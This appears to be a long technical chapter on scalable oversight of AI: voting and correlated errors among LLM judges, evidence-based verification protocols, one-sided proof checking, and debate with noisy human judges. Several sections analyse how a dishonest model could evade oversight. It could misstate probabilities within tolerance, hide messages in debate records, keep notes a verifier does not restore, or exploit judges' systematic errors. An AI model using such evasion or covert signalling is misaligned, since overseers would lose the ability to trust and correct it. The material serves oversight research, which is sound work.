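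His more practical scheme, multiplexing, carries each signal on a large bundle of lines and reads it as "yes" if nearly all the lines are on. Majority votes among randomly chosen lines restore the bundle after each operation. The result is the state of the whole bundle, so it doesn't depend on any single part. With enough lines, the chance of a wrong result can be as small as desired, provided ε is small enough.

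### Alternating splitting with voting

Recursive checking can also alternate between splitting and voting. Splitting a task among assistants lets them answer harder questions but multiplies their errors, which voting can then reduce. In 2016, Paul Christiano described this combination, which he called reliability amplification, as a companion to the splitting procedure behind iterated amplification.

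Suppose an answer depends on ten assistants, each of whom fails with probability ε, and any one failure makes the answer wrong. The answer is then wrong with probability about 10ε. If three independent teams of ten each produce an answer and the majority answer is used, the error probability falls to about 3(10ε)², or 300ε². This is lower than a single assistant's failure probability only if ε is below about 1/300.

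| Error rate at the start | After 1 round of splitting and voting | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.005% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 4.1% |

With five teams instead of three, the break-even error rate rises to about 1.2%. An assistant that starts below this rate can in principle keep becoming more capable and more reliable over any number of rounds, while one that starts above it gets worse.

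Christiano's proposal was meant for open-ended tasks, where counting identical answers may not work. Three assistants discuss the task, each proposes an action, and each votes for all the proposals it approves of. The group then picks at random from the proposals with the most approvals. If two assistants are bad, the group fails, but this happens with probability about 3ε². If one is bad, the other two have to recognize each other's proposals as good. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each assistant picks one at random. If the good assistants can't agree on an answer, voting cannot bring the error below 1%.

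The same difficulty grows when a task takes many decisions, because each assistant may have a different plan, and the group then depends on the assistant who understands the plan it chooses. The assistants also need to be about equally able, because a bad assistant that is much cleverer than the others could persuade them, and the chance that a group of three contains at least one bad member is about 3ε. Arguing also leaves less time for the task.

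Christiano assumed that an assistant is either good on every question or bad, and that the chance of drawing a bad one is ε. He treated assistants that are usually good but fail on particular questions as a separate problem, because copies with the same weakness would outvote any assistant that got the question right.

### What correlated votes are worth

Real judges fall between independence and complete agreement. Let r be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err on the same steps. If each vote is right with probability p, the share of right votes on a panel of n has variance

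(p(1−p)/n) · (1 + (n−1)r)

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. For m independent votes the variance would be p(1−p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

| Votes | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
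| 101 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent votes. When r = 0.2, that limit is five, and eleven judges reach nearly three quarters of it.

This number measures how steady the vote share is, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. In each of the panels below, judges err on 10% of steps on average and r is 0.2, but the kinds of hard steps that cause the correlation differ from panel to panel.

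| Where the judges err | Majority of 11 wrong | Majority of a huge panel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time on one step in six, 4% on the rest | 4.1% | 0% |
| Always on 2.2% of steps, 8% of the time on the rest | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 60% of the time on 6.7% of steps, 6.4% on the rest | 5.1% | 6.7% |

Eleven independent judges would be wrong 0.03% of the time, so all three panels err far more often than the first formula predicts. A larger panel still helps if the hard steps only make judges unsure, but not if they mislead most of the judges. In that case, the errors that remain are systematic.

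Those are also the errors that a dishonest debater would look for, however many judges vote.

### Panels of model judges

Developers often use several language models as judges, hoping that models from different companies make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This task is close to judging a single step of an argument. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

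The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their votes about as informative as 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while the best single model scored 71.8%. If the models had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

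Some of these items have no clear answer, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on RewardBench, a set of paired responses in which each pair has a fixed correct answer. There, the majority was right 92.7% of the time and the best single model 95.5%, though identifying the best model requires already having the right answers.

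Combining models from different companies helped little. Models from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than models from different families, and the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different families. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

Newer and stronger models may share even more of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges made from five small open models with two prompts each, so together they were worth about 3.5 independent votes. The correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 0.56 on 400 RewardBench pairs, so those three were worth 1.4 votes.

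Even so, the majority vote of those three was right 93.3% of the time. Eleven judges of mixed strength were worth 3.8 independent votes but scored only 91.5%, because accuracy matters as well as independence. The mixed panel did better on 300 pairs about the safety of responses, scoring 71.3% against 68.0% for the majority vote of the three strong models, which averaged 71% individually.

Hossain and colleagues also show that measured correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable, if the shared errors are confined to a subgroup of judges. They recommend testing a panel on a small set of examples with trusted answers before choosing a voting rule. In a test on eight sets of factual claims, this procedure selected a plain majority vote every time.

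Other panels give similar results. *SLMJury*, by Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), tested small models that were given the reference answer. Once individual accuracy was near 89%, three-model majority votes added only 0.06 percentage points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on multiple-choice questions and got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

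Weighting the votes has not solved this. The standard methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one, even when they could use correct answers to set the weights. Robust averaging helps with a different problem. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky point out in *RoPoLL* that a single corrupted judge can pull an average score arbitrarily far off. Their method tolerates corruption in up to half the panel, but it doesn't protect against an error that most of the judges share.

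Asking one model many times has the same weakness. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examines cases where most of a model's answers to a hard science question agree on something false. If every question had the same average error rate, this share would be at most 0.6% in three of the four setups and 8.8% in the fourth, but it was between 42% and 60%. An average error rate therefore hides questions on which the model keeps making the same mistake.

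*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same models with and without a chain of reasoning. Reasoning made them wrong less often, but when they were wrong, their answers were more likely to agree with each other. None of seven methods for weighting answers by confidence reliably beat a plain majority vote.

Pooling judges can help even when they share some errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between different models can check reasoning better than models trained to score each step. On 198 problems, the panel was unanimous and wrong six times. Four of these cases, or 2% of all the problems, were genuine shared errors, which agreement between the models could not have revealed. In one of the four, a chemistry problem, all the models followed the convention of giving a quantity per mole.

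Panels of people may be more independent than panels of models. From the spread of the 100 human answers per item, Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models. This estimate probably favours people too much, because the answer key was their majority answer, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

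## Accepting a claim after several checks by a person who errs at a known rate

Voting makes the answer to a single question more reliable, but a judge who can check only parts of a long claim must also decide how many checks are enough. Zhang and colleagues give a rule for a judge who questions a language model about a claim and sometimes makes mistakes. The judge accepts the claim once the passed checks add up to enough evidence. This keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit, provided somebody knows how revealing each check is and how reliably the judge carries it out.

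### The protocol step by step

Suppose a language model has multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, and given C as the product. Checking C by repeating the multiplication would take thousands of operations. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples instead uses a shortcut that the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published in 1977.

The claim stays fixed during the review. If the model changes an entry of C, the judge discards the evidence so far and starts again. In each round, the judge picks a random check by tossing a coin to set each entry of a list t to 0 or 1. The model multiplies B by t and then A by the result, and separately multiplies C by t. If C is the product of A and B, the two answers are the same. The judge recomputes both answers with a calculating tool and passes the check if they match.

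The judge rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. A running score called the evidence value starts at 1 and rises with each passed check. The judge accepts the claim when this value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim. For δ = 5%, the threshold is 20. If the rounds run out first, the judge rejects the claim. The judge may also ask the model to explain something, but this uses a round and doesn't raise the evidence value.

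How much evidence a pass adds depends on q, the highest probability that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and c, the lowest probability that the judge executes the check correctly. In the matrix test, q = 1/2. For example, if the third column of C contains an error, switching the third entry of t from 0 to 1 changes the two answers by different amounts, so they can match for at most one of those values.

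A false claim is sure to fail when the judge executes the check correctly and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability at least c(1−q). A judge who makes a mistake might also fail the claim by luck, but the protocol doesn't count on that. The effective pass rate of a false claim is therefore at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1−q)

With q = 1/2 and c = 0.9, q̄ is 0.55, so each pass multiplies the evidence value by 1/q̄, or about 1.82. After five passes the evidence value is 19.9, just below the threshold of 20, so the judge needs a sixth.

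### Why a false claim rarely reaches the threshold

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain this kind of evidence as money won by betting. A gambler could start with $1 and stake everything on each check. A pass would pay 1/q̄ dollars per dollar staked and a failure would pay nothing, so the gambler's fortune would always equal the evidence value.

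If the claim is false, each check passes with probability at most q̄, so a dollar staked returns at most a dollar on average. The gambler therefore can't expect to profit, whatever the stopping rule. If the gambler stopped on reaching $20 and had more than a 5% chance of getting there, the average final fortune would exceed 5% of $20, or $1. That is impossible because the gambler started with $1. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is therefore at most 5%. Mathematicians call a fortune that never grows on average a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching a high value.

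This argument doesn't require the rounds to be independent. The model may adapt its answers to earlier rounds, and the judge may switch to a different kind of check, as long as the judge fixes q before each check and the bet is still no better than fair. The judge may also look at the total after every round and stop at any time. Ordinary statistical tests lose their guarantee when researchers do this. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

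### What the judge's mistakes cost true claims

A true claim survives a round if the model gives an adequate answer and the judge executes the check correctly. If the first has probability at least a and the second at least c in every round, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)^n, where n is the number of passes needed. The table is for a model whose answers are always adequate (a = 1), with q = 1/2 and a 5% limit on false accepts.

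| Judge executes a check correctly (c) | Effective pass rate of a false claim | Passes needed | True claim accepted at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 50.5% | 5 | 95% |
| 95% | 52.5% | 5 | 77% |
| 90% | 55% | 6 | 53% |
| 80% | 60% | 6 | 26% |

A judge who is right 80% of the time needs only one more passed check than a perfect judge before accepting a claim, but may reject almost three quarters of true claims. As in a chain where every step must pass, one mistake can cause the judge to reject a true claim, while a mistake on a false claim at worst wastes a check. An 80% judge is realistic, since Ought's experiment suggested a false-reject rate of roughly 20% per step.

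The probability that an accepted claim is true depends on the share of claims that were true to begin with, as well as on the evidence value. With c = 90%, the judge accepts true claims at least 53% of the time and false ones at most 2.8% of the time (0.55⁶). If half of all claims are true to begin with, at least 95% of accepted claims are true. If only one in a hundred is true, that minimum drops to 16%. As with long chains, a rejection is weaker evidence. Starting from even odds, it may lower the probability that the claim is true only to about a third.

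More checks make the judge less likely to accept false claims but also less likely to accept true ones, so the number of checks has to fall within a range. Suppose a designer also wants the judge to accept true claims at least 80% of the time. With c = 99%, any number of checks from 5 to 22 meets both requirements. With c = 90%, no number does, because it takes at least six checks to reject false claims often enough, and the judge accepts true claims often enough only with two or fewer. Five checks can meet both requirements only if c is at least about 96%.

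The matrix test needs so few checks because one wrong entry makes at least half of all possible checks fail. Most claims lack this property. Zhang and colleagues also consider a schedule of ten conference sessions that must meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a randomly drawn requirement exposes the problem 1% of the time, so q = 0.99. A perfect judge would need 299 passes, and a judge with c = 90% would need 332. Requiring 332 passes leaves a true claim with practically no guarantee of acceptance.

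If the judge spends 80% of the rounds following up suspicious entries and draws the rest at random, the number of passes required rises to 1,663, because the protocol gives no credit for checks chosen on suspicion. A judge who never errs would do better to check each of the 100 requirements once.

### Making the protocol more forgiving

If the judge's errors are random, a majority of three votes on each check raises c from 90% to 97.2%. In the matrix example, five passes are then enough, and the judge accepts a true claim at least 87% of the time instead of 53%. This takes 15 judgments instead of six.

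Letting the review continue after a failure would also help. The gambler loses everything on a failed check only because they staked their whole fortune on a pass. According to Ramdas and colleagues, the best bet between two exact hypotheses is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the outcome is under each. If true claims pass at least 90% of checks and false ones at most 55%, a pass would multiply the evidence value by 0.90/0.55, or 1.64, and a failure by 0.10/0.45, or 0.22.

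This bet is still no better than fair when the claim is false, so the 5% limit holds. But a true claim now has at least a 91% chance of reaching the threshold within 20 checks, because it can fail up to three of them and still get there. The drawback is a longer review, since even a claim that passes every check needs seven checks instead of six.

### The error rate has to hold for every check

The guarantee requires c to be a lower limit for every check the judge might draw and every answer the model might give. As in a debate, a low average error rate is not enough. Suppose the organizer always misreads one room's timetable and so misses an overlap between two of Lee's sessions. If that is the only conflict, the schedule passes every check, and the organizer accepts it if there is time for enough rounds. The theorem allows this because c is zero for the check that should reveal the overlap,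 even though the organizer may execute 99% of the checks correctly.

The person's error rate is therefore harder to know than this section's title suggests. Zhang and colleagues warn that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks does not establish c. A dishonest model could also give accurate answers but present them in a way that makes the judge more likely to misread them. The theorem applies to random errors if someone can find a limit on the error rate that holds in these cases too.

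### Many small checks or one large one

The judge could replace the several small checks with one check of the whole claim, such as multiplying the matrices in full. This check has q = 0 because it exposes any error when the judge executes it correctly. Its effective pass rate is 1−c, so the judge must execute it correctly more than 95% of the time to keep false accepts below 5%. A small check can miss an error even when the judge executes it correctly, but the pass rates of several small checks multiply, so each added check lowers the chance of accepting a false claim.

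Let γ be the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a true claim. Then n small checks meet both limits if c for each of them is at least the larger of

(1 − δ^(1/n)) / (1−q)  and  (1−γ)^(1/n) / a

The left-hand expression limits false accepts and falls as n grows, while the right-hand one limits false rejections and rises with n. For five matrix checks with δ = 5%, γ = 10% and a = 99%, they come to 90.1% and 98.9%. The judge must therefore perform each small check correctly 98.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the full multiplication. Small checks have the advantage only when the judge can meet this stricter standard on them but cannot reach 95% on the full multiplication.

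To compare one large check with several small ones, Zhang and colleagues assume that c rises with effort and falls with mental load, the amount of material the judge has to read and keep in mind. Dividing a fixed amount of effort among several checks leaves less for each. The judge is therefore more likely to get all the small checks right than the large one only if their combined load is low enough to make up for the reduced effort. Expertise makes a heavy load easier to handle, so an expert may do just as well with the large check.

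The table gives their results for two 20-by-20 matrices, with limits of 5% for accepting a false claim and 10% for rejecting a true one.

| Review | False claim accepted at most | True claim accepted at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five small checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| One full multiplication, with half the assumed load | 3.4% | 96.6% |

The five small checks meet both limits, while the full multiplication lets through too many false claims. This conclusion would reverse if the load of the full multiplication were half as large, and nobody has measured that load. The example also favors small checks because the assumed formula gives the maximum benefit at a fifth of the effort, so dividing the effort does not reduce the benefit. The calculation shows that the small checks can have the better guarantee, but it does not show that people would make fewer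 mistakes with them.

### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues tested no human participants; their simulations use language models in both roles. The simulations build on *Trust but Verify* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers. One model answers a question and defends its answer, while a second model challenges the answer and decides whether to accept it. The second model does not draw prescribed checks or add up evidence, so the simulations do not test the theorems.

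The value of a judge's acceptance as evidence can depend on how difficult the material is. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged answers by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among answers that Sonnet never changed, Haiku accepted 67% of the correct ones and 15% of the wrong ones. On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Acceptance was therefore useful evidence of correctness only on the easier questions. *Trust but Verify* anticipates both false rejects and false accepts when a verifier works near the limit of its competence.

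In another test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet had the right answer but was instructed to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that its judge was a smaller model. The difference could easily be due to chance. These figures cover only two strategies, while the theorem covers every possible one. Training a model against the judge could produce strategies that get more wrong answers accepted.

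### Confirming an error before rejecting a solution

Zhang and colleagues' rule limits false accepts and tolerates many false rejects. The priorities change when AI systems produce many candidate proofs, few of them valid, and experts have time to read only some. Wrongly rejecting a valid proof may lose a discovery, while an expert can still catch an invalid proof that gets through. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore limit false rejects and, within that limit, try to reject as many invalid solutions as possible.

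OSVerify separates finding errors from confirming them. A language model looks for errors in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter. For each proposed error, a language model reads the full solution 16 times, each time voting on whether the error is substantial, minor or not real. OSVerify rejects the solution if any one error gets enough "substantial" votes. Human experts then review the remaining solutions.

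The researchers compared this with 16 votes on whether the whole solution is valid. The table shows, for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, how many invalid solutions each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones.

| Solutions | Votes on the whole solution | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam mathematics competition | 38% | 70% |
| Hard2Verify, competition problems | 69% | 85% |
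| First Proof, research problems | 36% | 58% |

On average, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than voting did, or 57% fewer after Nie and colleagues trained the model that confirms errors. If 100 of 1,000 candidate proofs were valid and the rates for the research problems applied, experts would receive about 380 invalid proofs after OSVerify and about 580 after voting, along with at least 95 valid ones in both cases.

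Nie and colleagues also tried rejecting a solution if any of the 16 votes on the whole solution was against it, which is similar to Zhang and colleagues' rule of rejecting a solution after one failure. On the Putnam and First Proof solutions, this always rejected more than 10% of the valid ones. It worked well in only one of the six combinations of model and test set, GPT-5 mini on Hard2Verify, where it rejected 83% of the invalid solutions and none of the valid ones.

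With false rejects limited to 5%, increasing the votes on whole solutions from 16 to 64 did not help gpt-oss-120b on the Putnam or First Proof problems. The remaining errors look systematic, because the model kept giving the same wrong verdicts. More votes did help when the model was asked about a specific error and no false rejects were allowed. On First Proof, going from 10 to 30 of these votes raised the share of invalid solutions rejected from 39% to 57%. But if the model never proposes the real error, more votes cannot confirm it.

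For these comparisons, Nie and colleagues chose how many votes were needed to reject a solution using the same solutions on which they measured success. In a fairer test on the Putnam problems, they set this threshold using 100 other valid solutions. With a target false-reject rate of 5%, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting on whole solutions could not reject any. Two out of 50 is within the target, but the sample is so small that the true false-reject rate could be as high as 12%.

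With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area of mathematics. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held up after corrections. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, a judge who found the same mistakes would have rejected all 11 papers.

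## Debate protocols for judges whose answers vary

Voting and repeated checks require many human judgments because each step or check needs its own. In a debate, the judge evaluates only one step, so a protocol can use all its repeated judgments on that step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023; ICML 2024), Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how to do this when the judge answers yes with some probability instead of always giving the same answer.

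A debate protocol is "doubly efficient" if the judge does far less work than the full computation would take and the honest debater does little more work than it would need to solve the problem alone. The dishonest debater may use unlimited computing power. In the 2018 version of debate, the honest debater might have had to search through every possible solution to win.

### When the judge's answers are fixed

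Suppose a procedure has T steps, some of which require the judge to answer a question. Alice claims the procedure ends in "yes", and Bob disputes this. In the first protocol, they keep halving the dispute, as they did with the invoices. Alice states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through, and Bob picks the half with the error. Somebody has to read the stated memory contents each time, which is slow if the memory is large.

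The second protocol avoids most of this reading. As in the earlier debate over logic gates, Bob names one wrong step in Alice's written record. In both protocols, an honest debater's running time is proportional to T log T, only slightly more than the procedure itself takes.

The debaters have to predict the judge's answers, because they run the whole procedure and people answer only the disputed question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that people do this only during training, and that afterwards users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

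### One round with a judge whose answers vary

People often disagree about a question, such as whether a study of caffeine has a clear methodological flaw, so the second model treats each answer as coming from a randomly chosen person, independently of the others. Alice now claims that the procedure ends in "yes" with a probability of at least 2/3. If her claim is false, that probability is at most 1/3, since the theorem leaves out the cases in between. The debate over each step goes as follows.

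1. Alice states the probability that the next answer is "yes", given the earlier answers it depends on. For the caffeine study, she says 75%.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole part, so 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43.
3. Alice records a "yes" if the result is no greater than the probability she stated, and a "no" otherwise. Here she records a "yes", because 0.43 is less than 0.75.
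4. Bob may object. If he does, the debate ends and many people answer the disputed question. Bob wins if the share who say "yes" differs from Alice's figure by more than a set tolerance, and otherwise Alice wins.
5. If Bob does not object, they move on to the next step. If he never objects, the last recorded answer decides the debate.

The sum is uniformly random as long as either number is, so neither debater can bias the recorded answers. A dishonest Bob gains nothing by objecting to an accurate figure, because the sample will probably support Alice. A dishonest Alice loses if she misstates a probability by a lot. However, she can misstate the probability at every step by less than the tolerance.

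### Questioning a debater from a saved state

The second step of each round works only if neither debater knows the other's number. If Alice saw Bob's 0.81 first, she could choose her own number to produce whichever answer she wanted. The protocol prevents this through cross-examination, in which a participant can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. With language models, this can mean running several copies, or asking the same model again after removing the later messages from its context.

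Cross-examination also stops a debater from adapting its answers to the dispute. Suppose Alice has worked through a computation in which step 500 combines the results of steps 200 and 300. If she knows that step 500 is in dispute, she can report results for steps 200 and 300 that make it look right. A copy of Alice that has just finished the computation, and is asked only for the result of step 200, doesn't know which step is in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer. A false computation is therefore likely to produce a contradiction somewhere.

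*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI from late 2019 that introduced cross-examination to debate. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are too long to write out in full.

Questioning from a saved state can also be useful without an opponent. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) let a verifier restore a single model to the moment after it has worked out a long message, then ask for one bit of that message. The verifier can repeat this for other bits, and no answer can depend on the other questions. Unlike debate, which needs one of its two debaters to be truthful, this method does not need a truthful model, but it works only for computations that tolerate some wrong answers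 from the judge. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier does not restore. A debater with such storage could also defeat cross-examination, because its copies could find out what the others had been asked.

### How far small misstatements can move the result

The effect of many small misstatements depends on the procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two questions about a population in which everybody answers yes or no: what the average answer is, and whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. Small errors in each person's probability of answering "yes" hardly affect the average, but even a tiny error can ruin the odd-or-even result. For example, suppose 100 people would all certainly say "no", so the number of "yes" answers is zero, which is even. If each person instead had a 1% chance of saying "yes", the average would rise by one percentage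 point, but the number would be odd 43% of the time.

The Lipschitz condition puts a limit on this sensitivity. Let O be the judge and O′ any other judge, with different answer probabilities. A procedure M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input,

|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K · D

where D is the largest difference between the two judges' probabilities of answering "yes" to any one question. If no probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the result shifts by less than K points. K is about 1 for the average and about 100 for the odd-or-even question. For a procedure with T steps, K is never more than proportional to T.

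The theorem sets the tolerance according to K, and the proof uses d = 150K, rounded up. An honest Bob objects if Alice's figure differs from his own estimate by at least 1/(2d), and he wins if her figure differs from the sampled share by at least 1/(4d). When K = 1, these differences are 0.33 and 0.17 percentage points. Misstatements too small for an honest Bob to object to can change the final probability by less than 1/150 in total, apart from rare sampling errors.

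The table gives the bounds for the two protocols with cross-examination. The first three rows leave out constant factors, and l is the length of a question to the judge.

| | Judge's answers fixed | Judge's answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's time | T log T | K²T log T |
| Verifier's time | l log T | K² + l log T |
| Human judgments | constant | K² |
| Alice wins if her claim is true | always | at least 3/5 of the time |
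| Alice wins if her claim is false | never | at most 2/5 of the time |

The same bounds on human judgments hold if Alice also has to come up with the solution, such as a plan for reviewing the caffeine studies and a justification for it. Repeating the debate widens the small gap between 3/5 and 2/5. The majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be wrong at most about 2% of the time, but reaching it would take up to 101 times as much work.

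### What K costs in human judgments

The protocol establishes what the procedure would output with a judge who makes random errors, so the procedure itself has to tolerate those errors, for example by taking a majority vote at each step. The advantage of debate is that the debaters simulate these votes, and people vote only on the step in dispute.

The number of people needed there grows with K². The proof uses 192·d²·ln 100 answers, or about 20 million when K = 1. A tighter analysis could probably lower this. For a rough estimate, suppose the debaters know the judge's probabilities exactly and the final result may move by up to 10 percentage points, which still leaves true claims ahead by 57% to 43%. Alice's figures may then be off by up to 10/K points. To catch larger misstatements, the sampled share should be accurate to about 5/K points, which takes about 384K² answers at 95% confidence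 by the usual formula for opinion polls.

The table applies both figures to four procedures. Both arguments in it are sound, and the judge errs at random 10% of the time, as in the earlier voting calculations.

| Procedure | K, roughly | Judgments without debate | With debate, rough guide | With debate, proof's constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one person one question | 1 | 1 | 380 | 20 million |
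| Check 100 steps with 11 votes each | 7 | 1,100 | 19,000 | 1 billion |
| Check a million steps with 29 votes each | 20 | 29 million | 150,000 | 8 billion |
| Ask 100 people and report whether the number of "yes" answers is even | 100 | 100 | 4 million | 200 billion |

By the rough guide, debate saves human judgments only for the million-step argument, and with the proof's constants it saves none in any of the four cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the savings require K to grow more slowly than the square root of T. They also checked a version of the theorem, with somewhat different constants, in the proof assistant Lean. The factor of K² is harder to avoid than the constants, because halving the sampling error takes four times as many answers.

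These judgments all answer the same question and must be independent, so a designer would need thousands of different people to look at one step, or a few people who could somehow answer afresh each time. In the proof, an honest Alice also simulates about 80 million answers at every step of a million-step procedure with K = 1. She must predict people's answers very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may be more than AI systems can do.

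### The average answer still counts as the truth

More samples give a better estimate of what people think, but people may be wrong. Suppose the disputed step is an invalid inference that 71% of people would accept, as in the 1983 syllogism experiments. An honest Alice has to give 71% as the probability of a "yes", so if Bob objects, the sample supports her estimate and he loses.

The protocol therefore handles random errors, provided the procedure can tolerate them, but it cannot correct systematic ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this problem as future work in their conference slides. Correcting systematic errors requires further assumptions about where they occur.

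### Room for a hidden message

Even when the verdict is right, the tolerance leaves Alice some freedom in the figures she states. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that she can use this freedom to send a message unrelated to the verdict. In their example, Alice argues truthfully that a bridge is unsafe, but selects her evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though nobody asked her to assess the cause. Rewarding her for winning does not discourage this, because many different arguments win.

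In the mathematical version, Alice knows a hidden yes-or-no fact. She raises every probability she states by a small amount Δ if the fact is true and lowers it by Δ if it is false. If Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest Bob will almost never object, and Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the procedure says "yes". But the shifts slightly change how often she records a "yes", so the record gradually reveals the fact. The information it contains about the fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until little uncertainty remains. If Bob does object, the exact probability Alice stated can reveal the fact immediately.

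With the proof's constants, this is a very slow way to send a message. When K = 1, Δ must be below about 0.04 percentage points. If the honest probabilities are all near 50%, an observer who knows them needs about four million rounds to guess the fact with 95% accuracy. At a Δ of one percentage point, the observer would need about 7,000 rounds. A looser tolerance would require fewer human judgments but let the message through much faster.

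Holland and colleagues propose giving Bob a second kind of objection, which he can raise when Alice's figures have drifted in one direction over the last W rounds. The smallest steady shift that Bob can catch this way is 1/(d√W), so a longer window lets him catch smaller shifts. They prove that an Alice with a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time if she does not shift her figures, but at most 1/150 of the time if her shift is large enough to catch.

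Catching a shift of 1/(16d) takes a window of 256 rounds, and people have to answer the question from every round, which requires over 500 times as many judgments as an ordinary objection. Alice could still hide a message by alternating the direction of her shifts in a pattern that the observer knows, because the shifts would cancel out in Bob's average. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the steady shift, not to keep the record free of hidden messages.

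### How much of a debate somebody has to read

Debate requires human judgments, but someone must also read parts of the debate to find the disputed step. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, from the input and the debaters' messages together, to reach the right verdict however the dishonest debater plays. This number can grow even when the number of human judgments stays the same, because identifying where the error is takes more bits in a longer procedure.

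If the answer to a problem depends on all n bits of its input, the verifier has to read at least log₂ n bits. The value of each bit it reads can determine which bit it reads next, so a verifier that reads q bits can reach fewer than 2^q different positions, and these must include every input bit. For an input of a million bits, the minimum is about 20. A verifier that chooses at random which bits to read, and may be wrong a third of the time, still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

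Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can settle with messages of reasonable length and a fast verifier. The verifier in such a debate might normally have to read everything and carry out a long calculation. Instead, Alice writes out that calculation too, and Bob names a step in it that is wrong. Conversely, any problem that needs so few bits has a debate of reasonable length. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with the addition of a fixed hint for each input length.)

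It is hard to prove that any particular problem needs much more than the minimum number of bits. A proof that a problem with easily checked solutions requires log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that every circuit for that problem has at least 8n gates. The best lower bound proved so far for such a problem is about 5n, so this would be a breakthrough in complexity theory.

These results assume that the verifier reads and checks every bit correctly. A person might make random mistakes, but these are easy to correct when there is so little to read. If a person misread each of 23 bits 1% of the time, independently, at least one would be wrong in 21% of debates. Reading every bit three times and taking the majority would reduce this to 0.7% and require 69 readings. Judging the disputed step is harder, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the total.

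## Arguments that stay sound when some steps are wrong

Asking more people makes the ruling on a single step more reliable. Another way to cope with errors is to build the argument so that its conclusion holds even if a few steps are wrong. Whether this is possible depends on the aggregation rule.

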